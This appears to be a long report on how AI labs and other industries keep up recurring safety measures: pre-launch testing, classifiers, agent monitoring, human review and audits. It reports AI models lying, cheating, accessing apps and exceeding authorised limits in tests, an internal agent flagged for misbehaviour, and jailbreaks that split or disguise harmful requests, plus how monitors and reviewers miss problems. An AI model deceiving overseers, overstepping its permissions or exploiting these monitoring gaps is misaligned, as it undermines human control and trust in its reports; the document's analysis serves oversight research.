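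The new structure could still weaken protection. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, which might matter for a danger that combines several fields. But specialists who work alongside the people building a model may find problems earlier. OpenAI's system cards from September and November both include a preparedness assessment, so the work has continued, but outsiders can't tell from the cards whether it is as thorough as before.

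### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it was not taking enough care. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

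He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. The practice is useful because millions of users will find problems that no test team would think of. But it makes safety depend even more on upkeep, since the company has to notice and fix each problem before it does much harm. If a misuse is rare but catastrophic, fixing the safeguards after the first failure might be too late.

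Robinson was well placed to judge because he had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That is about one launch every three and a half months, compared with four in eleven weeks in autumn 2026, although he may not have worked on every launch. He is one former employee, and others at the company may disagree. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

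### Tests that stopped a launch

Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. The tests raised concerns about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards, The News International reported in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

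Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The cancellation is strong evidence that OpenAI doesn't test its models only for show, though one case doesn't prove that the testing always catches such problems.

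OpenAI also expanded some of its testing in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

OpenAI also added an alignment test that a model has to pass before employees can use it. Testing this early makes sense after an incident in which the models did damage before any public launch. Testers also check that jailbreaks found on earlier models no longer work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

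Labs may also test each other's models. A rival's testers have the skills to find problems and little reason to overlook them. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to this.

OpenAI therefore seems to be running more kinds of test than before, on more models and with less time for each. Whether this gives better protection depends on how good the tests are, which can't be judged from their number.

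### Money, speed or rivals?

There is only weak evidence that labs shorten testing to save money. Time probably matters more to them, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a testing team costs $1 million a week, and a new model will bring in an extra $30 million a week once it is on sale. Cutting testing from eight weeks to two saves $6 million in wages and brings in $180 million from six more weeks of sales. A company in this position would pay for more testers if they let it launch sooner.

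If the work could be divided perfectly, the company could hire four times as many testers for two weeks, get the same amount of testing for the same $8 million, and launch six weeks earlier. But some steps have to happen in order, and more staff can't shorten that sequence much. SecureBio had to find the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI could fix it, and OpenAI had to fix it before anyone could test the new version.

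The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. The clauses about riskier rivals also make competition an explicit consideration in safety policy. Robinson complained about speed, and the US mines discussed earlier faced similar time pressure when metal prices rose.

Two pieces of evidence fit cost pressure better. The first is the Financial Times's report that OpenAI's testers had fewer resources as well as less time. But without staff and budget figures, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI cut the resources or spread them over more models. The second is the change to the Preparedness team, which OpenAI called streamlining before a stock market listing, according to Constantin's original article. But a reorganisation in which nobody lost a job would have saved little money.

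The right remedy depends on why testing has declined. A bigger safety budget helps a lab that is short of testers. If the launch date is the problem, the lab needs a minimum testing period or someone with the authority to postpone the launch. A lab that hurries because its rivals do may drop both of these safeguards unless its rivals accept the same rule.

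## How much do AI labs spend on classifiers, monitoring and human review once a model is running?

A lab can finish testing a model before launch, but it has to keep paying for classifiers, AI monitors and human reviewers as long as anyone uses the model. The reviewers check some of what the monitors flag. Labs mostly disclose these costs as shares of computing power or numbers of cases, not in dollars. At Anthropic, classifiers now add about 1% to the computing power needed to run a model, and people review about 50 records of AI agents' work a week, out of tens of millions.

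### How classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that might, for example, allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain restricted chemicals. The first version, from early 2025, used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

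Further testing showed that attackers could break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced its two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. Successful attacks fell by more than half, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the previous two combined. Better engineering later reduced the computing power the safeguard needed.

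The savings came in two steps. Cunningham and colleagues first trained the classifier from a newer model and made the software around it more efficient, which cut its cost to a third. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, costing about a third as much per request. The small classifier checks everything and passes on the most suspicious 10% or so. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per request, the two together cost

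1/3 + (10% × 1) = 0.43 units.

A flag from the small classifier only triggers a second check, so the classifier can be set to flag many more requests than one that refuses requests on its own, which would be useless if it refused 10% of them.

The small classifier now accounted for about 77% of the cost (0.33 / 0.43), so it offered the most room for further savings. Anthropic replaced it with a probe, which reuses the AI model's calculations. The table shows the cost of each version. The two middle percentages are estimates based on cost ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report.

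| Version | Extra computing power | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 23.7% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both | about 36% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large one | about 7% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then large classifier with a probe | about 1% | 1 | 198,000 |

The percentages depend partly on which model the classifiers protect, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model. Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4, a large model. But the classifiers also became about 27 times cheaper between the first version and the last, which is enough to explain the whole fall in the percentage.

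It is less certain that the last version protects better than the first. At the first version's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds. Still, the results make it unlikely that the cheaper last version protects much worse than the first, and it refuses far fewer harmless requests. This remains the clearest case of better engineering reducing a recurring safety cost.

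### What a lower running cost changes

Managers looking for savings are less tempted to cut a cheap safeguard. If a lab spends $1 billion a year on running a model, the first version of the classifiers would add $237 million and the last about $10 million. Use of the model would have to grow about 24-fold before the last version cost $237 million a year.

But retraining costs don't fall with running costs. In the hypothetical budget given earlier, the company spent $400,000 on running its classifier in the first year and $300,000 on retraining it. If running costs fell as far as Anthropic's did, they would drop to about $17,000. Retraining would then make up 95% of the recurring cost, so any further savings would have to come almost entirely from retraining.

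Low cost also doesn't guarantee that a lab uses the classifiers everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in coverage and reports that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models. Loosening can be reasonable if a filter blocks too much legitimate research, but a figure for the computing power used per check wouldn't reflect either event.

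### A hundred thousand flags and fifty reviews

Labs also have to monitor their own AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Monitoring agents costs much more than screening chats. OpenAI's monitoring of its research uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, close to the share that Anthropic's first classifiers needed.

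In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research compiled what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about this monitoring. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies, and the researchers want the government to set a standard for what labs must report.

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. That is one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and about 50 a week reach a person. People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million overall. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August risk report, the reviewers are researchers in AI control, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they misbehave.

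OpenAI's figures imply that 10 to 100 of every million internal coding sessions go to further review. This is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable. One company may count a short exchange as a session while the other counts a whole day's work, and their monitors may have different thresholds. The figures also cover only part of each company's activity. Anthropic's come from its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors "most" of the settings where it uses its leading models.

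Anthropic probably spends very little on this human review. Even if each transcript took an hour, 50 a week would be little more than one full-time job. Reviewing all 100,000 weekly flags at that pace would take 2,500 people, who would spend most of their time on false alarms, so no lab is likely to do it.

The counts leave out the ordinary supervision that agents get from the engineers they work for. Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, corrected its course and approved the results. Someone who approves an agent's code may notice a problem that the monitors missed. But Anthropic has warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, so this supervision is probably weaker than it sounds.

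### Is this erosion or sensible filtering?

Human review can be adequate even if it covers only a tiny share of cases. The classifiers in the previous example became cheaper because a quick check handled most of the traffic, and a filter can reduce the work of human reviewers in the same way. If the filter removes 99,950 false alarms and passes on the 50 cases that matter, reviewing more would waste money.

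You can't tell from the number of reviews whether that is happening. In an invented example, 100,000 flags include 40 real problems, and people review exactly 50 cases in each row of the table.

| Situation | Real problems that reach a person | Share the person recognises | Real problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter, careful reviewers | 36 | 90% | 32 |
| Good filter, hurried reviewers | 36 | 50% | 18 |
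| Poor filter, careful reviewers | 10 | 90% | 9 |

A lab in the third situation would miss more than three quarters of the problems its own monitors had flagged, and its published figures would look the same as in the first.

Problems can also be missed at earlier steps. The monitor has to cover the activity and flag the problem, the flag has to pass the filter, and a person has to recognise the problem. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, the system catches only about 66% of problems (0.9⁴), so a lab could report a very good monitor and still miss about a third of them.

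The miss rate of the later steps, especially human review, is not available. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by placing known failures in real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries or its human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

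Reading a random sample of the discarded flags gives only a rough limit on how many real problems were missed. If a lab reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the discarded flags are real problems, which could still mean nearly 1,000 a week. The lab would get a much more precise answer for the same effort by planting known problems and counting how many get through.

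Human review may be unreliable. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people worked with AI agents secretly instructed to favour a particular option. The people chose that option 86% of the time, though some might have chosen it anyway. Reviewers who see only cases that software has selected and summarised might be similarly easy to sway. But the people in the trial were making research decisions, while a reviewer who opens a flagged transcript already suspects a problem.

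Showing that review has eroded would also require evidence that protection used to be better. Pistillo and colleagues give only one figure for Anthropic and one range for OpenAI, which is not enough to establish a trend. A fall in the share of agents' work that humans review would be easy to miss, however, because the total amount of that work is growing. By November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The evidence so far does not show whether human review is sufficient.

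### When thousands of flags arrive at once

A review team that keeps up in an ordinary week may fail in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years.

That is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic's filter passes on fifty cases a week, but its staff may be able to review more. Flags from a single incident also tend to be similar, so a reviewer could deal with many together. Twenty people each reviewing 25 cases a day would finish in ten working days. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe one.

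Even ten days is a long time to spend reviewing flags if the agents keep working. Waymo faced a similar queue during the San Francisco blackout, and taking cars off the road was better than hiring enough assistants for the worst day. A lab can likewise pause the agents while people review the flags. A larger backlog then means a longer pause rather than more harm from the agents, but only if someone has the authority to pause them and uses it quickly.

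Anthropic says its routine reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity, and within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to learn from a problem but usually far too late to stop it, so labs need a separate process for urgent alerts, with people on call.

### Two and a half hours to stop an agent

This process can be slow even after a person starts reviewing a case. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, and human review began three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that.

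| Stage | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the behaviour to the flag | up to 15 minutes | 9% |
| From the flag to a person | 3 minutes | 2% |
| From the start of the review to the stop | about 150 minutes | 89% |

Hiring more reviewers would have saved at most three minutes, and a faster monitor at most 15. Most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the case. The reviewer may have needed time to understand what had happened, to find someone who could stop the run, or to decide that the case was serious enough to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues don't say which. If a company reported only how quickly its staff respond to flags, the result would look excellent but leave out most of this delay.

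Stopping the run took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows for its highest-priority alerts. The rule may not have applied to this alert, or may have taken effect later, so the delay doesn't prove that anyone broke it. But the delay does suggest that the person on call also needs to be able to stop the work.

Software could respond faster than any person. Some monitors already block an action before it happens, but they generally block only that action and let the agent continue. If a lab let its monitors shut down whole runs, every false alarm would interrupt useful work, and people would lose some control over what the agents may do. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that labs should report separately how many flags AI systems resolve without human review. Otherwise a lab could shorten its response times by removing people from the process without outsiders knowing.

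### Why human review becomes harder to justify

The wages of a few reviewers are a minor expense for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI. The main drawback of human review is the time it takes, which matters more as the rest of the work gets faster.

Suppose a research task takes ten hours, eight for the AI agents and two for a person who checks the result. Dropping the check would make the task 1.25 times as fast. If the agents become ten times faster, their part takes 0.8 hours and the whole task takes 2.8 hours, 71% of which is the check. Dropping the check would then make the task 3.5 times as fast, although the check still costs two hours of wages.

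Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Much of this is probably waiting for instructions rather than safety checks, but labs face similar pressure to reduce both. In a race with rivals, a lab that keeps its human checks falls further behind as its agents improve.

A lab can reduce this pressure without dropping the checks. It can let agents continue with harmless work while a person reviews the risky part, or require human approval only for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. People still make the biggest decisions at these companies. Anthropic says it is considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take over more of its research, but it hasn't said which decisions.

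### Safety's share of computing power

Monitoring and safety research both draw on the same limited computing power as a lab's other work. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%.

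It is hard to say whether 6% is a lot. The figure covers a single week, and a week just before a launch might look very different. It is also a share of research computing only. If half of a lab's computing power went to research and half to serving customers, 6% of its research computing would be 3% of the total. But classifiers that screen customers' requests might not count as research, so the figure might leave out some of the spending on safety. It also depends on what a lab counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

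Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down AI development. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic published it regularly and calculated it the same way each time.

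It has also discussed reserving some computing power for safety work as one way to slow development. The effect of such a promise depends heavily on its wording. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power this year and promises to give safety 20% of that amount every year. If its total doubles annually, it will have 800 units in the fourth year, and it can keep its promise by giving safety 20 units, or 2.5% of the total. A promise of 20% of each year's total would give safety 160 units that year. If safety work grows with the number of agents and experiments, only the second promise keeps pace with it.

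A fixed share can also be wasteful. Anthropic's classifiers now need a small fraction of the computing power they once did. A lab that had to keep using the old amount would gain nothing by making its classifiers more efficient, unless it could move the freed computing power to other safety work. Reports on computing power should therefore also include measures of protection, such as the share of problems that monitors and reviewers catch.

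### The check that dropped out of METR's assessment

Outsiders currently have to take the 6% on trust. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which mainly examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic allocates to safety, but this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

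They don't say who removed it or why. METR may have run out of time, or the data may have been hard to interpret, so the omission isn't evidence that the 6% is wrong. But METR was unusually well placed to check it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic itself describes computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

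Even a completed check might have given the public few details. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which could well include a precise breakdown of computing power. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so it might have been able to say whether the 6% was roughly right without revealing the underlying numbers.

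Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not done so. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices and monitor figures such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. If they can publish their findings, outsiders could see whether that share falls when the company is under pressure.

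## What stops recurring safety measures from being cut?

A recurring safety measure is easiest to cut when nobody requires it and nobody would soon notice its absence. A law can require it, and tests or outside auditors can show when it has weakened. A company can also replace the measure with something that needs less upkeep, or agree in advance when to reduce it. Some evidence supports most of these remedies, but companies have found ways around several.

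### Minimums set by law

When the law sets a minimum for a safety measure, a company that is short of money has to save somewhere else. For example, US nuclear regulations require at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on shift at a plant with one running reactor, so the owner can't cut the shift to three operators in a bad year.

Nursing homes provide better evidence of what such rules achieve because researchers can compare homes before and after a state introduces one. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) examines rules in California and Ohio that set a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. Nursing hours rose by 5% on average. Inspectors reported fewer severe violations, and residents did better on some conditions that need intensive nursing.

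The homes also found cheap ways to comply. The rules counted an hour from a nurse's aide the same as an hour from a professional nurse, so homes shifted towards aides. They also cut support staff, whose hours didn't count at all. A law that required a certain number of content moderators or AI reviewers could similarly lead companies to use less-trained staff if it ignored training.

Operators can also get round a minimum by meeting it only when they expect to be checked. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) used payroll records to track daily staffing in US nursing homes. Staffing was much lower at weekends. It rose around the time of an inspection and fell again afterwards.

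Governments can also remove a legal minimum. In 2024 the US government adopted a national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per nursing home resident per day, at an estimated cost of $43 billion over ten years. Nursing homes objected that they could not afford or find the staff. Federal courts struck down the main requirements in 2025, and the government repealed them that December, before they had taken effect.

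In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill on remote assistants for driverless cars. It would set standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take to reach them and what companies must report. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum number of assistants, so a company could meet the first three standards and still double the number of cars each assistant supports, although its reports might show this.

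### Minimums that go out of date

Companies often object that fixed minimums raise costs without adding safety, and some evidence supports them. Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, also studied California's nursing home law. He found that homes with few staff hired more, but he found no clear improvement in the quality of care.

A fixed ratio can also lock in an old method. Suppose a law requires one remote assistant for every 20 driverless cars. The invented fleet of 100 cars needed that ratio, but the fleet of 3,000 needed only 76 assistants, and the law would require the company to employ 150. The extra 74 would cost about $13 million a year at $30 an hour and would be most useful in a rare emergency such as a blackout. The company would also have less reason to improve its software, because cars that needed less help would still require the same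 number of assistants.

Regulators can allow a smaller crew if the company proves that fewer people are enough. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator accepted a crew of three licensed operators for a proposed NuScale plant with up to twelve small reactors and a single control room. The company had first tested crews on demanding scenarios in a simulator.

A law could also require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require a robotaxi company to answer 99% of its cars' requests within ten seconds. The company would then break the rule if it spread the same number of assistants over too many cars, while better software would help it comply. This approach works well for waiting times, which a computer can record. It is much harder to use for accuracy, because a company doesn't normally know how many problems its reviewers have missed.

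### Planting errors to test the checkers

One way to check whether reviewers are catching errors is to plant some and count how many they find. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples from US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows, or face sanctions.

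Planted errors quickly show when review has got worse, because a company can plant many more errors than occur on their own. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 90% of serious problems, and a staff cut lowers this to 70%. If four serious problems a year reach them, they will now miss an average of 1.2 a year. The first miss will come after about ten months on average, and someone will still have to discover it.

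Now suppose the company plants 50 errors a month and sets an alarm to go off at ten or more misses. Before the cut, the reviewers miss five a month on average, and the alarm goes off by chance in about 2% of months. After the cut, they miss 15 on average, and the alarm goes off in 96% of months. The manager who made the cut will probably see the damage within weeks, early enough to reverse it.

Covert tests can reveal that a safeguard is weak before an attack does, but the safeguard may stay weak afterward. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The Transportation Security Administration retrained its screeners, but testers reportedly still got through most of the time in 2017.

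Pistillo and colleagues want AI labs to test their human reviewers in a similar way. A lab would plant flaws throughout its AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and report the share that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It would also slip flawed proposals into decisions that people have to approve, such as whether to start a large training run, and count how often the reviewers rejected them. This second test would show whether the reviewers were exercising judgement or just agreeing with the AI.

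The extra work looks modest. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, so another 50 a month would increase their reading by just under a quarter. But if the lab plants flaws only at the start of the process, its monitors may catch or discard most of them before they reach a person. To measure the reviewers separately, the lab would have to put some flaws directly into their queue. It would also have to remove every planted flaw afterwards, because any left in place would create the kind of danger the test is meant to detect.

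Pistillo and colleagues warn that test results would probably overstate normal performance, since both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Clinical laboratories usually know which samples are tests, though not the correct answers, so they could give those samples extra care or ask another laboratory what it found. US rules forbid both, but extra care leaves much less evidence than asking another laboratory.

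A company that tests its reviewers by planting errors can choose errors that are easy to find, so an outsider should choose them and change them often. A company under cost pressure might also cut the tests along with the reviewers, unless someone outside expects to see the results.

### Audits and the White House accord

Outside auditors could be the people who expect recurring safety measures to be carried out. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that oversees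 all three.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the government. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
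| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

These are mostly deadlines for starting something. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can presumably decide how demanding they are. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to hold one.

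Even so, the accord could add protection that many labs haven't promised before. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. But an audit team needs money every year, and it will be as easy to cut as the measures it checks unless the commitment specifies how often the team must report.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a company misses a deadline, the government can embarrass it, and customers may notice. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The threat of legislation is probably the strongest pressure the accord can apply, but it is weak while the president opposes new AI safety rules.

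State law can do a little more to prevent these cuts. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large AI company violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine wouldn't stop a company like the one in the earlier example, which gained $180 million in sales by cutting six weeks of testing. The law may also encourage vague promises, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a commitment to test "as appropriate".

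Whether audits work depends a lot on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report illegal pollution levels as just under the limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

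The AI companies will hire their own auditors, like the ordinary factories in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Readers might then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

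Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results suggest she is right to worry. Cost pressure also affects auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that without a credible market, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't.

An audit can protect a recurring measure only if the audit is repeated too. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A lab that cut its reviewers in January would then be questioned about it by spring.

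Publishing figures is cheaper than an audit, and the EU's Digital Services Act already makes large platforms publish their moderator numbers. But the figures are of little use if a company can redefine them each year. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders can't tell a sensible update to a safety framework from a weakened promise unless the company publishes a list of changes and its reasons.

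### Replacing upkeep with something built in

A company can also protect people by using safety measures that need less upkeep. Anthropic's cheaper classifiers left managers with much less to gain from cutting them. A built-in measure can go further and remove most of the recurring cost.

From 1998 the European Union required new cars to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Drivers didn't have to remember to do anything, and nobody could save money by using it less often. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The Engine Immobiliser*, estimate that the requirement reduced car theft in the Netherlands by 40% or more, even after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars.

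Thieves eventually learned to copy or relay the signals of electronic keys, so manufacturers had to improve the technology. A one-time measure can safely replace a recurring one when the danger changes slowly, or when the new measure removes the dangerous ability altogether, such as by giving an AI system no means of moving money.

The replacement also has to do everything the old measure did. Uber's tablet couldn't watch the road, and the company had switched off the Volvo braking system that might have helped. A careful company would run both measures together for a while and test them with the same planted errors. But that means paying for both at once, so a company under cost pressure will be tempted to skip the comparison and may learn only later what the old measure caught.

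### Reducing oversight on a schedule

Some oversight should shrink as evidence builds that a system is safe. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the system's work in three stages. Another company, Doctronic, had already started a Utah pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the patient numbers for the first two stages of Doctronic's pilot.

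| Stage | New acne prescriptions | Renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews decisions afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physician checks a sample | Every week | At random |

The second stage of the renewal pilot may involve less checking than the table suggests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that stage, which would be about 100 for 1,000 patients.

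For renewals, the state requires Doctronic's AI to get good results, not just see enough patients, before it reaches the next stage. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the AI must show "consistent safety" in the first stage before the second can begin. When a physician disagrees with the AI, reviewers score how risky the disagreement was. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

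The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to a safety protocol for twelve months, and nobody can change the protocol without the written consent of both the company and the state. The public information about the acne pilot's stages is mainly patient counts. The pilot may well also have a condition on results similar to the other pilot's, since the same state office runs both.

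A run of cases without a serious mistake would be weak evidence on its own. If 1% of the AI's prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such error in the first 100 patients. The next table shows how high the true error rate could be, with 95% confidence, after such a run.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
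| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

For acne, 3% may be acceptable because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. But 100 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill.

The weekly sample can become less protective as the business grows. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week and 1% of prescriptions are wrong. They will find an error about once every five weeks, whether the AI treats 200 patients a week or 2,000. But in those five weeks, the smaller service will have issued about 10 wrong prescriptions and the larger one about 100. The company might reasonably keep the sample at 20 as it grows, because 20 cases measure the average error rate equally well at either size. But more people are then harmed before anyone notices a problem.

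In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot. The state refused, replying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but in the third stage physicians will no longer review every renewal.

A schedule like Utah's has an advantage over the cuts at Uber because people set the terms before they know how much money the next step will save. Uber dropped its second operators without waiting for a test result, and before the results were in, Tesla's chief executive announced a date for removing the safety monitors. In Utah, a company that wants to skip a stage has to ask the state to sign.

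A good schedule should also say when oversight increases again. Factories have used such rules for decades. Under a US military standard for inspecting deliveries, a supplier can move to lighter inspection after ten consecutive accepted batches, but returns to normal inspection after a single rejected one. Utah can also tighten oversight of its renewal pilot, but only if an official decides to, possibly against the wishes of a company with thousands of satisfied customers.

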